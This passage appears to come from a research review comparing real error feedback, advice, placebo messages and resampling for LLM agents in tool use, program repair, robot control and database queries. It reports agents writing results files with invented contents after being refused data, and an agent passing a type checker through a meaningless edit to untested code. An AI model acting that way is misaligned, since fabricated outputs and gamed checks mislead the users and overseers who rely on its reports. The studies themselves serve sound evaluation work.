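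Woo and colleagues also computed Gumaan's corrective gain on their scenarios. It averaged +0.45 per token in the smaller group and +0.52 in the larger one, so the record of a failure usually made the failed call less likely, though it made the call more likely in about 12% of cases. The average in Gumaan's models was −1.03. Model size or the choice of calls may explain the change of sign. Gumaan inserted deliberately broken calls that the models were unlikely to write, while many of Woo and colleagues' calls were probably sensible but happened to fail. After temporary errors, making the failed call less likely was undesirable.

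### What a fair test of content has to hold fixed

If an experimenter rewrites an error and also moves it to a new message, the move alone could cause any change in the agent's behaviour. A test of content therefore has to keep the position, the speaker's role and the surrounding transcript the same. Xu and Wu's comparisons do this, but their results might differ if the texts appeared in a user turn.

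Where a reasoning error appears also affects whether models explicitly reject it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some conditions they also presented an identical copy as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. With the most effective of these labels, the rate of explicit rejection rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve settings. An extra copy inside the model's own reasoning barely helped. Final answers changed little, because the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

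*NavHarness* (2026) uses the better design, which varies the content but keeps it in the same place. When its navigation agent gets stuck, a new attempt starts with a note from the failed one. These new attempts succeeded 56.1% of the time with that note, 31.7% with an empty note and 35.0% with a note from a different task. Notes from other tasks have the same form, so the 21-point gap between them and the failed attempt's own note is reasonable evidence that the content helped. It isn't conclusive, because the agent may have got stuck on different tasks in each condition.

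### From single decisions to whole tasks

Advice worked less well in real transcripts than in the invented scenarios. Woo and colleagues inserted errors at 30 points taken from coding sessions and tested one model from each size group. C3 raised the share of correct next actions from about 21% to 56% for the smaller model and from about 23% to 58% for the larger one. The scoring was lenient, since a response with several calls counted as correct if any one of them was right.

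Woo and colleagues then built C3 into the software that runs the model. This software had to recognise and classify errors from their text. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool failures, success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 to 70 billion.

| ToolMaze success (%) | Temporary fault, without C3 | With C3 | Permanent fault, without C3 | With C3 |
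|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | 2.7 | 28.3 | 48.3 | 51.0 |
| Larger models | 45.0 | 55.0 | 51.0 | 62.0 |

For the smaller models, nearly all the gain came from retrying after temporary faults. Success on a permanent fault means the agent stopped at the broken tool, not that it finished the task.

The software attached the right advice to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and the wrong advice to 3.9%. When the harness was given the exact kind of every fault, success was another 16.8 points higher for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones. That harness put its advice in the tool result, where advice usually helps less, so better information can apparently make up for poor placement.

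C3 had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, a set of longer tasks with visible and silent faults. The changes were −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones, and advice based on the exact fault didn't help either. Loud/Quiet scores the final state of a whole task, which one better decision may not change much.

A small test with a coding agent shows why stopping matters. Two Qwen3 models tried to fetch data from a service that always refused access. Without C3, the 8-billion-parameter model made an average of 7.7 requests and wrote a results file in 33% of runs, while the 32-billion-parameter model made 3.8 requests and wrote a file in 50%. The contents of these files were made up, since neither model ever received the data. In all 12 runs with C3, the agent made one request, wrote no file and reported the refusal. The advice included an instruction to inform the user,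 so this result shows the agent following a clear instruction more than diagnosing the problem.

### Recovery advice against a neutral reminder

C3 gives the agent an extra message as well as advice, and the message alone might prompt another attempt. Gupta's *AgentFaultBench* (2026) controlled for this by comparing advice with a neutral reminder. The agents worked in a private installation of GitLab, a platform for storing code and tracking problems ("issues"). They had to read some files, create one issue and one report, check the result and return a short structured answer. The prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report, so the difficulty was in carrying out the steps.

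Gupta injected faults such as short rate limits, server errors and revoked permissions. If the agent tried to finish with steps outstanding, the harness could give it one more turn. A neutral reminder told the agent to take that turn and allowed it to keep or change its answer. This reminder is placebo feedback, although the agent could infer from its timing that something was unfinished. The advice listed the unfinished steps, warned against repeating completed writes or getting around a refusal, and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

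| Model | Pairs with known results | Only the run with advice succeeded | Only the neutral run succeeded | Change with advice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 216 | 2 | 20 | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 | 8 | 8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 188 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 |

The GPT-4.1 result is inconclusive because, depending on the outcomes of its 28 missing pairs, the change could lie anywhere between −4.63 and +11.11 points. The model's score also depended heavily on whether it followed the required procedure. In fault-free runs with the neutral policy, it created the correct issue and report in all 32 cases with a known result, but fully succeeded in only 17 because it skipped required reading and checks.

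All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses involved rate limits that lasted one or five seconds. Each time, the agent received the advice, made no further calls and reported that the rate limit had left the task incomplete. On rate-limit tasks alone, the advice lowered success by 25 points. Xu and Wu's agents also tended to give up after reading about a rate limit, but in this experiment the comparison agents saw the same kind of error and usually carried on.

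The instruction to report an incomplete task may have caused the harm. In a follow-up with 12 runs per condition, GPT-4o mini succeeded 9 times with the full advice, 11 times without that instruction, and 12 times when the advice also named the tools it still needed. It also succeeded 12 times with the neutral reminder, so the improved advice removed the harm but did no better than the reminder. These numbers are too small to establish which words caused the harm.

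Results from the newer GPT-6.1 Sol suggest that sentence is an incomplete explanation. In a separate study, the original advice lowered the model's success by 7.91 points, with 17 losses and no wins. Every loss came from a fault in which the server rejected the first three attempts to write anything. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 17 of 36 such runs under the neutral policy and in none with the advice. It also succeeded in none when the advice was revised to remove the last sentence and name the tools. The model had to keep trying to get past this fault, and the remaining warnings may have discouraged it from doing so. The same caution could be sensible in a real outage.

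### Why the revised advice did better

Gupta later tested a revised policy with GPT-4o mini on six related tasks. The final state was correct in 161 of 192 planned runs with the policy, compared with 142 of 192 with a neutral reminder. One run with advice has no known outcome. The table gives the number of correct results for each type of fault.

| Fault | Planned runs per condition | Neutral reminder | Revised advice |
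|---|---|---|---|
| Request never sent | 24 | 9 | 20 |
| Reply lost after a successful write | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| Reply lost, then an out-of-date reading | 24 | 19 | 22 |
| Rate limit | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| No fault, false verification or server errors | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Permission revoked | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The revised policy changed much more than the wording. In both conditions, the harness now retried automatically after rate limits and server errors, so advice had little chance to make the agent give up after those errors. The gains came from new faults that left the agent unsure whether its write had succeeded. For these faults, the advice suggested a next step, such as listing the existing issues, and added facts from the harness's records. When a reply had been lost, those facts included the number of the new issue, which the agent had never seen.

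Gupta removed the issue numbers in a further test on lost replies. The agent succeeded in 47 of 48 runs without them and 46 of 48 with them, so it didn't need the numbers. But the other facts remained, and no condition offered the suggested steps alone. The 161 correct results therefore support giving an agent better information together with advice, but don't reverse the earlier finding about advice alone.

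Other successful interventions also combined the two. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) added a notice to the tool result that identified a problem and listed tools that could help. Success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, which shows that text in the tool result can work. Agents switched to a listed substitute after 48.6% of the notices. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that targeted hints rescued many failed tasks, while extra rounds of reasoning helped less. But a test that gives hints only to failing agents can't measure how often the same hints would make a successful agent stop.

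The revised policy did not measurably improve the results of stronger models. In an earlier test on three tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable run with a known outcome when the harness supplied only automatic retries, so advice could improve almost nothing.

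## Program repair with real, empty and unrelated feedback

When a coding agent's first program fails its tests and its second one passes, the agent may have used the error feedback or just benefited from another attempt. Computers can check thousands of programs automatically, so researchers can easily give every method the same number of attempts and compare how many problems each solves.

Comparing feedback with resampling can give a different answer from comparing it with a placebo, because a repair prompt usually also contains the failed program, which can make the next attempt worse.

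### Repair against resampling at equal cost

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared repair with resampling in Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model wrote several programs for a problem. If none passed the tests, the model read the error from each failed program, briefly explained what had gone wrong, and wrote a repair. In the resampling condition, the same model wrote the same total number of programs from scratch.

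The result depended on how the attempts were divided between new programs and repairs. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, GPT-4 wrote ten programs and then one repair of each, and its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Several different starting points evidently helped more than many repairs of the same program. Gains from repair were larger on some hard problems, reaching 34% for GPT-3.5 on competition questions.

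These small differences don't show that the models ignored the errors. Both repair and resampling succeeded more often on easier problems, and it's hard to predict which will do better.

Olausson and colleagues got clearer evidence about the effect of content by changing only the explanation. They asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 failed programs by GPT-4, with two people looking at each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. When it used its own explanations, 33.3% of the repairs passed, compared with 52.6% when it used the human ones.

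GPT-4's repairs therefore depended heavily on the text it was given, but it may often have just followed instructions, since 42 of the 80 human explanations proposed a specific small change. GPT-4's own explanations did so in 54 of 80 cases, so the human ones didn't work better because they proposed more fixes. They were more often right. On a quick reading, 7 of them were plainly inaccurate, compared with 32 of GPT-4's.

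### Feedback from an unrelated problem

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained two Llama 3.1 models to use test results. The models could write up to three programs for each problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. After a failure, they received the failing inputs with the expected and actual outputs, an exception, or a notice that the program had run out of time or memory. Training rewarded a model when its final program passed all the tests, including private tests withheld from the model.

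The table gives the percentage of problems solved with three independent programs and with up to three programs linked by feedback.

| Model | Independent programs | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Without the training, feedback helped about as much as resampling. The untrained Llama models often wrote the same program again even though the feedback pointed out its errors. After training, feedback added 6.3 points for the smaller model and 9.8 for the larger one.

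Training might only have taught the models to make their second and third programs more varied. To test this, Gehring and colleagues ran an incorrect solution to a different problem against that problem's tests and showed the model the result as feedback. The conversation still ended as soon as the model's own program passed the real public tests, so being asked to continue correctly indicated that the program had failed, even though the details of the feedback were wrong.

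The trained models repaired far fewer programs with mismatched feedback, and the drop was larger when they were allowed more turns. The drop was much smaller when a problem counted as solved if any of ten separate conversations produced a correct program. Gehring and colleagues infer that a model with useless feedback falls back on trying different programs, one of which may be right. Real feedback made success more reliable within a single conversation. Both explanations for a successful second attempt therefore seem partly true of these models.

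Some of the loss may come from confusion, though, because mismatched feedback can show inputs in a format that the current problem never uses. An empty message would have been a useful extra control. The closest thing in the study is a separate 8B model that trained with only "Give it another try" after each program. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% for the model trained with feedback. But it always had to write three programs, even if the first was correct, and it was never told whether any of them had passed. The 5-point gap therefore includes the benefit of knowing that a program failed, as well as of knowing why.

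### Separating the failed program from the facts about it

A repair prompt usually combines the failed program, an instruction to fix it and some facts about the failure. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the effects of these parts in three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were short Python exercises from two standard benchmarks. İşcan kept only cases in which a model had written eight programs and none had passed the public tests. This left 290 cases from 202 different tasks, since a task that two models failed counted twice.

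Each model wrote four new programs per case in each of five conditions. A case counted as solved if at least one of the four passed both the public tests and a further set of tests that were not shown in any prompt.

| Condition | What the prompt added to the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Nothing | 26 |
| Failed code | The best failed program and an instruction to write a corrected, different one | 8 |
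| Test facts | Up to six inputs that the failed program got wrong, with the correct outputs | 15 |
| Code plus facts | The failed program, the instruction and the test facts | 26 |
| Code plus placebo | The failed program, the instruction and equally many general statements | 11 |

The placebo statements kept the bulleted form of the test facts but contained nothing about the failure. One was "the result is deterministic for the same inputs". The two prompts were also almost the same length, averaging 1,483 and 1,476 characters.

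All five conditions used the same cases, so İşcan could compare them case by case. Only the cases that one condition solved and the other did not help to decide which of the two is better. Code plus facts solved 21 cases that the failed code alone did not, and the reverse happened in 3, a lead of 18. Against the placebo, the counts were 22 and 7, a lead of 15.

If the facts made no difference, each of those last 29 cases would be equally likely to favour either condition, like a coin toss. The probability that at least 22 would favour the facts is then

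$$p = \sum_{k=22}^{29} \binom{29}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{29} \approx 0.004$$

This is good evidence that the content of the facts mattered in this sample. The placebo comparison is the fairest in the study because both prompts included the same failed program.

Yet code plus facts did no better than resampling. Each solved 26 cases, only 6 of which were solved by both. This small overlap is weak evidence that the methods suit different problems, because when success is this rare, even two nearly identical prompts will mostly solve different cases by chance. In a sixth condition, İşcan used the resampling prompt and added only the sentence about having failed. This solved 23 cases, just 8 of which ordinary resampling also solved.

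The sixth condition also helps explain the tie. Telling a model that it had failed made little difference (23 versus 26), but also showing it the failed program reduced the total to 8. Adding the facts then offset this drop. The failed program may have led the models to write something similar, as Gumaan's measurements of copying suggest. It also made the prompt much longer, and İşcan didn't separate the effect of the length from that of the code.

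When the test facts appeared without the program, the models solved 11 fewer cases than with resampling, even though the facts gave them more information about the task. The counts were 12 and 23, and a gap at least that large in this direction would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The facts helped only when shown with the program they contradicted. The models may have compared the two and found the fault, or the facts may have reduced the failed program's influence on them. A good control would show examples that the failed program already handled correctly. These would have the same form and also describe the task, but would not identify an error.

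The experiment also differed from ordinary debugging. The prompts included the correct output but never the failed program's actual output. In 250 of the 290 cases, the list of facts stayed the same in all four rounds, so the model was mostly retrying with similar information rather than learning from each new failure.

### How far the content result holds up

İşcan repeated the comparisons on 60 cases outside the main sample, and there the placebo did better than the real facts. The models solved three cases with the placebo but not the facts, and one with the facts but not the placebo. These four informative cases are too few to settle much. If the facts won 76% of informative cases in the long run, as they did in the main sample, they would win at most one of four about 5% of the time. At 56%, the lower end of the main sample's 95% interval, this would happen about 23% of the time. The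 reversal is a reason to suspect that the main sample overstated the effect, but it doesn't show that there is no effect. The smaller sample also had a different mix of models, with no cases from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Later follow-ups are more damaging. In the main results, code plus facts did best on near misses, where the failed program already passed at least a third of the public tests. It led resampling by 10 in those 109 cases and trailed by 8 in the 159 cases where the failed program passed none. This makes sense, because a nearly correct program is worth keeping. But İşcan found the pattern only after looking at the results, so it needed a new test.

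In a fresh run on 69 near misses, code plus facts led resampling by 6 and the placebo by only 1. İşcan then tried richer feedback that included the program's actual outputs and any exceptions, which led resampling by 3 and the placebo by 1. İşcan had registered the main comparisons in advance, but not these follow-ups. However, the follow-ups used the cases where feedback had looked most promising, so a content effect as large as the main sample suggests should probably have appeared here too.

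These results don't prove that feedback and resampling are equivalent. In İşcan's tie, each solved 26 of 290 cases (9%), and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with feedback that raises the success rate by about half or cuts it by about half. To show equivalence, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 2 points, and show that the whole interval lies between −2 and +2. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so even with another exact tie this would take about 290 × (4.4/2)², or 1,400 cases.

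### When the placebo solved more tasks

The later study, *Form, Not Content*, had a much smaller sample. İşcan found that placebo feedback led to a passing program in 12 of 40 hard cases, and real error content in 10. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in pass rates runs from about 24 percentage points in favour of the placebo to about 15 in favour of the real content. A case-by-case analysis could narrow this range, but 40 cases would still be too few to rule out a useful benefit from the real content.

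Under İşcan's two-gate rule, a lead of four cases (ten percentage points) over the placebo would still have counted as a failure.

The real feedback in this study was a prompt from a learned controller, not just an error message. The controller sorted the errors into categories, chose one of six repair strategies and based the prompt on both. The poor result with real feedback could mean that the model didn't use the error content, or that the controller chose badly.

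İşcan also tried training the model on the error content. One version was trained on 1,964 examples that paired tasks and failed programs with their real errors. Another was trained on the same material with the errors shuffled between tasks. The first version solved 8 cases, the same as the model with no extra training, and the shuffled version solved 10. These differences are again too small to rank the methods.

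All of these counts use only the public tests, because İşcan planned to run the hidden tests only after a positive result. In the earlier study, between a quarter and two fifths of the cases with a public pass had no program that also passed the hidden tests, depending on the condition. The placebo's two-case lead could therefore easily disappear or reverse under the full tests.

### Removing detail from type errors

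*Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents* (Krishnamurthi and Flatt, 2026), which used a larger model, did find that detailed errors help. The study focused on type errors, which occur when a program uses the wrong kind of value, such as a list where it needs a number. Its programs were in Shplait, a teaching language that works out the type of each value from how the program uses it. As a result, the type checker may report an error away from the actual mistake. For example, if line 10 wrongly produces a list and line 50 tries to add it to a number, the checker may report line 50.

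Krishnamurthi and Flatt took ten correct programs of 54 to 113 lines and made six faulty versions of each, with one small edit per version. Every fault had to make at least five tests fail, because they had found in an early version of the study that an agent could otherwise satisfy the type checker with a meaningless edit to code that no test reached.

They compared four levels of feedback. At the lowest level, the type checker was off and the agent saw only the failed tests. The second level named the two conflicting types. The third added the place where the checker found the conflict, and the fourth added the other expressions that had led to it. At the last three levels, the agent also saw any failed tests once its program passed the type checker.

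The table gives the percentage of successful repairs in 600 trials per level. For the last column, Krishnamurthi and Flatt replaced all meaningful names in the programs with two-letter codes.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, coded names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
| Conflicting types | 41.7 | 93.3 | 54.0 |
| Types and one location | 47.8 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
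| Types and all related expressions | 52.8 | 95.7 | 69.7 |

For Qwen2.5-Coder, repairs rose by 11 points from the shortest type error message to the longest. Extra attempts can't explain this, because the agent had the same opportunities to retry at each level. A bug sometimes added a location to the shortest message, which probably made the difference smaller. The experiment had no placebo message of equal length, but it is hard to see why length alone would help an agent find a fault.

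Almost all successful repairs came on the first edit, and many unsuccessful runs used up all their retries. The details seem to have helped the agent choose a good first edit, and later rounds of feedback added little.

The overall trend is statistically strong, but the test treats ten runs on the same fault as independent evidence. Comparing results by program is more cautious. The longest message did better than the shortest in eight of the ten programs, which is moderate support for the trend.

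More detail also made some repairs much harder. One balanced-tree program called `cons`, which adds one item to a list, where it needed `append`, which joins two lists. Qwen2.5-Coder fixed this in all ten runs when the error message gave only the types, and in all ten when the message also pointed to `cons`. When the message listed the other related expressions too, the model succeeded only twice. The opposite happened with a fault in a queue program, which the model never fixed with either of the two shorter messages but fixed in all ten runs with the longest. The extra detail in a longer message can include the real cause, but can also give the agent more places to look.

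Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired nearly everything when the names were meaningful, so the messages could add little. With coded names, the gap in repair rate between the shortest and longest type error messages grew from 2.4 to 15.7 points. This fits Xu and Wu's finding that the wording of an error matters little when the agent can see the fault without it. Even with coded names, Haiku often recognised the algorithm, for example that a program was finding shortest paths in a graph.

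The coded programs also produced an exception to the general trend, because Haiku did worse with only the two conflicting types than with the failed tests. Test results show what a program should produce, which can be more useful than a type error that doesn't give a location. Krishnamurthi and Flatt note that their lowest level changes the kind of feedback as well as removing the type checker, so it isn't just a less detailed version of the others.

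### Why detail helped in one study and not the others

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a success for feedback. Krishnamurthi and Flatt compared more detailed errors with less detailed ones, and in İşcan's main sample, real facts also did better than a placebo. They tied with resampling, which Krishnamurthi and Flatt didn't test. Krishnamurthi and Flatt's agents might have done just as well by making several attempts with no error message, although that seems less likely for the faults that an agent fixed in all ten runs with one message and in none with another.

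The tasks probably matter more. Each type-error program was correct except for one small edit, so the agent mainly had to find the fault. İşcan's models started from programs that might have been wrong throughout, on tasks they had already failed eight times. Knowing that an input gives the wrong answer is little help to a model that can't write the right algorithm. İşcan's near misses were presumably more like the type-error programs, and feedback looked better there at first, but the follow-ups didn't confirm an advantage over the placebo.

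The messages differed too. A type error can point to the part of the program that caused the problem, while İşcan's test facts gave only inputs and correct outputs. To use them, a model has to work out what its program would do with each input and trace any wrong output to a line of code, which is hard for a model with a billion parameters.

Size may explain some of the difference, since Qwen2.5-Coder 14B is about nine times as large as İşcan's largest model. But small models have some sensitivity to errors. In Gumaan's log-probability tests on Python repair, they gave the failed program a slightly lower probability after real interpreter output than after a neutral reply. And a large model doesn't always benefit much from feedback. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which hadn't been trained to use feedback, gained only about a point from it over resampling. The 8-billion-parameter version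 gained over six points after such training, so a model's training may matter as much as its size.

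## Robot programs and database queries retried on mismatched or simplified feedback

Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested whether feedback has to describe the agent's own failure or whether any sound advice about the task would help as much. İşcan's placebo and Gehring and colleagues' feedback from unrelated problems don't answer this question. Aphale and Singh used a model that writes programs for a robot arm. On their main tasks, feedback from a different failure helped about as much as feedback on the model's own failure.

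An earlier paper, *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found that most of the models it tested completed more robot tasks when they could read their program's output and errors and continue over several turns. It didn't compare this with resampling, so it left open whether the feedback itself helped.

### Fresh programs and fixed templates

Aphale and Singh had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, write Python programs to make a simulated robot arm lift a cube or stack one cube on another. The model saw no images, but its programs could look up each object's exact position. The model succeeded on 18.9% of first attempts, and the main test used 252 of the failures.

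After each failure, the simulator returned every object to its starting position. The model could then try again up to five times, writing each new program without seeing the failed one. A set of rules sorted failures into 14 categories, each with a fixed template containing a diagnosis and instructions. For example, if the program had lifted a cube and let go, the model received the diagnosis that "the object was lifted but then released" and instructions to keep holding the object and never open the gripper immediately after lifting.

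To create mismatched feedback, Aphale and Singh replaced each template with one from another failure on the same task. All 627 replacements came from a different category. In another condition, the model received the same template after every failure on a task, usually the one for the most common kind of failure. They counted a failure as recovered if any of the five retries succeeded.

| What the model received on each retry | Recovered (%) | Lead of matched feedback (points, 95% interval) |
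|---|---|---|
| Matched feedback | 85.3 | – |
| Mismatched feedback | 86.1 | −0.8 (−6.3 to +4.8) |
| One fixed template per task | 86.1 | −0.8 (−6.7 to +5.2) |
| Nothing (resampling) | 68.3 | +17.1 (+9.9 to +24.2) |
| Rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1 | – |
| Matched feedback and the failed program, to edit | 21.4 | +63.9 (+56.7 to +70.6) |

Matched feedback beat resampling by 17 points, so it contained something useful. Mismatched feedback did just as well, which means most of the benefit can't have depended on a correct diagnosis. The feedback probably helped because the templates contained good general advice. For example, an instruction to grasp the cube at its centre before lifting it can help any program for these tasks, whatever went wrong last time.

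Repeating rules from the prompt did no better than resampling, so extra text doesn't explain the benefit. In an earlier version of the experiment, a placebo made of generic instructions recovered 30 points less than resampling. But every prompt in that version referred to a repair plan, even when there wasn't one, so the model may have wasted effort treating the generic text as the plan.

### What the confidence intervals leave open

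A correct diagnosis might still raise recovery by almost five points or lower it by six, but even a five-point gain would be less than a third of the lead over resampling. Aphale and Singh also combined results from 354 failures on four tasks, using models of two sizes. Matched feedback did 2.3 points better than feedback from other episodes, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.6. The data are compatible with a small average benefit from matching across these tasks, but not with a large one.

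The swap may have removed less than it seems, because different categories often share a repair. The templates for a missing grasp, a failed grasp and a grasp in the wrong place all include the instruction to move to the object's centre and close the gripper. A model could therefore receive the wrong diagnosis with the right repair. Some of the labels may also have been wrong, since Aphale and Singh checked the labelling rules only on faults they had scripted. Both problems would make matched and mismatched feedback look more alike. A stricter test would give each replacement a different instruction as well as a different diagnosis.

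The model also had little use for a diagnosis. It couldn't see the failed program, so it couldn't look for the fault, and a diagnosis could help only by warning it about a mistake that its next program was likely to repeat. (In İşcan's main sample, facts about a failure helped only alongside the program they contradicted.)

When Aphale and Singh did show the model its failed program and asked for an edit, recovery fell to 21.4%. In their earlier tests, edited programs had differed less from the failed program than freshly written ones, which fits Gumaan's findings on copying. But the instruction was different too, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. They didn't test mismatched feedback in this condition, although a correct diagnosis should matter most when the model can see the program it has to correct.

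They also tried feedback more specific than any template. The model read its failed program and the execution log, wrote a critique, and used the critique to write a new program. This recovered 56.0% of failures, compared with 70.6% for resampling in the same test. A model this small may write poor critiques, so the result doesn't show that accurate critiques would be useless.

### The same guidance before any failure

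If the templates contain general advice, they should help before anything has gone wrong. On 700 new scenes, Aphale and Singh put the fixed template for the task into the prompt for the first attempt. First-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. Within six attempts, the model solved 92.4% of scenes, compared with 89.6% when it received matched feedback after each failure. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Guidance from the start also used fewer tokens per solved scene (2,087 compared with 2,578).

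These results are close to what we would expect if the model learned nothing from its failures. Suppose every attempt without guidance succeeds 19.3% of the time, every attempt with guidance succeeds 36.9% of the time, and attempts are independent. If guidance arrives after the first failure, the chance of success within six attempts is

$$1-(1-0.193)(1-0.369)^5 \approx 0.919$$

The same calculation for the other conditions gives these percentages:

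| When the model received guidance | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| After the first failure | 91.9 | 89.6 (matched), 90.1 (fixed) |
| From the first attempt | 93.7 | 92.4 |

Real scenes vary in difficulty, which would lower the observed figures and could hide a small benefit from learning. But the fit is good enough that learning isn't needed to explain the results.

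The prompt with early guidance also had a longer general instruction, and it kept the line reporting that "attempt 0" had failed, although the model hadn't attempted anything yet. Aphale and Singh say they can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the new instruction. However, retries in the resampling condition used the new instruction without any guidance, and they recovered 66.7% of failures within five attempts. That is about 20% per attempt, hardly more than the 19.3% with the original prompt, so the guidance was probably responsible for most of the improvement.

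Fu and colleagues' results also suggest that prior training can supply much of what this model lacks. They trained the same model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful programs, and its success rate at lifting a cube rose from 25% to 80% with a single attempt and no error feedback.

Fixed guidance is a useful control because, unlike a placebo, it shows whether the content of the feedback has to depend on the failure. If Aphale and Singh had compared matched feedback only with resampling and a placebo, they would have found a large benefit and could easily have credited it to learning from mistakes.

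### When the advice didn't suit the task

The general advice could also do harm. Aphale and Singh tested 40 failures on a nut-insertion task in which the gripper has to hold the nut by its rim. The template for a failed grasp still contained the instruction to grasp the object at its centre. The model recovered from 39 failures (97.5%) with resampling and 33 (82.5%) with matched feedback, a loss of 15 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 27.5).

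This is evidence that the model used the content of the templates. The same grasp advice was followed by more success on the cubes, which it suited, and by less success on a task it didn't suit. The tie between matched and mismatched feedback could mean that the model ignored the text and responded only to being told that something had failed, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the tasks. Broken code doesn't explain the lower success either, because about 85% of the model's programs were valid both with and without the templates.

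The model apparently followed the advice literally in some cases, even though it already had enough information to find a working grasp. Without advice, it nearly always solved the task within five retries. The evidence is indirect, though, because Aphale and Singh don't report where the arm grasped the nut and didn't test a placebo on this task. Some of the loss might come from the extra text itself, since generic text had also lowered recovery on the cubes.

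Feedback from other episodes did even worse on this task, recovering 62.5% of failures. That is 20 points below matched feedback, by far the largest gap between the two in the study. The mismatched feedback may have introduced the centre-grasp instruction in cases where the arm hadn't failed to grasp anything. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 40 failures, but it is a reason not to assume that the tie on cube tasks holds for every task.

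Matched feedback also recovered 19.6 points less than resampling in one test of cube lifting, where the cube's position had been shifted and the model sampled its programs with less randomness. Aphale and Singh don't explain this. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, recovered the same 52 of 55 stacking failures with matched feedback and with resampling, so these tasks are too easy to show whether larger models benefit.

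### When the cause of the failure is hidden

The cube tasks had no hidden obstacles. The model failed mostly because it wrote poor programs, and the same advice could fix many of them. Robot tasks in *LEAF* contain hidden traps, such as an almost invisible lid on a box, and telling agents the specific cause of a failure made a large difference. The benchmark restarted agents after a failed first attempt and gave them different amounts of information. The table shows the percentage of retries that succeeded.

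| Information about the failed attempt | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 43 | 29 | 28 |
| Also the measured error | 53 | 50 | 25 |
| Also the hidden cause | 93 | 71 | 61 |
| Also a working repair | 83 | 86 | 58 |

Each model had between 14 and 18 failures and retried each one twice per condition, so differences of ten points mean little, but the gain from learning the cause is much larger for all three models. Without the cause, agents often repeated the decision that had led to the failure and changed only details such as speed or position. In one task, a card with a weight hidden in one end tipped off a shelf when the robot slid it out heavy end first. In 10 of 11 later attempts, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 slid it out heavy end first again.

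Agents could also get useful information from their own records. Opus 5.5 recovered from 36 of 57 failures within two retries when it kept its full history, and from 14 when it started each retry with no memory, which is equivalent to resampling.

*LEAF* doesn't show that information has to follow a failure to be useful, since a warning about the lid would presumably help on the first attempt too. It also had no control in which agents received the cause of a different trap. The benchmark's designers wrote the explanations, which reveal more than an ordinary error message usually would. The results still limit what we can conclude from the cube tasks. General advice can replace a diagnosis when the advice already covers the problem, but general advice about picking up objects wouldn't cover an invisible lid.

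### Raw database errors and written hints

Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, simplified feedback in a different way, by keeping the original error and removing the explanation that a harness adds to it. Their agents translated questions into Cypher, a language for querying graph databases, which store records and the relationships between them.

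The LAST-CQ system checks whether a query is valid and returns any results. If the query fails either check, the system can compare it with the database's schema (the types of record, relationship and property it contains) and have a language model write hints for correcting the query. In one example, the agent used `YEAR()`, an SQL function that Cypher doesn't have. The hint gave the Cypher equivalent, which the agent then used.

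Prokopiou and colleagues replaced these hints with the database's own error text and kept the checks, the retry limit and the record of earlier queries the same. The comparison covered 1,917 queries that had needed correction, pooled from six models' answers to 2,471 questions. After correction, 20.9% of queries returned exactly the right result with written hints, compared with 19.9% with raw errors. The hints did slightly better with four models, tied with one and did worse with DeepSeek-V3.

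Raw errors are informative, however. When a query calls an unknown function, the error message normally includes that function's name. The experiment therefore measures the value of added detail and can't show what would happen without any feedback content. Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from detecting a failure and sending the query back for another attempt. They acknowledge that they didn't test retries without feedback content, which they would need to do to support that conclusion fully. Their results are equally compatible with raw errors already containing most of what the agent needs.

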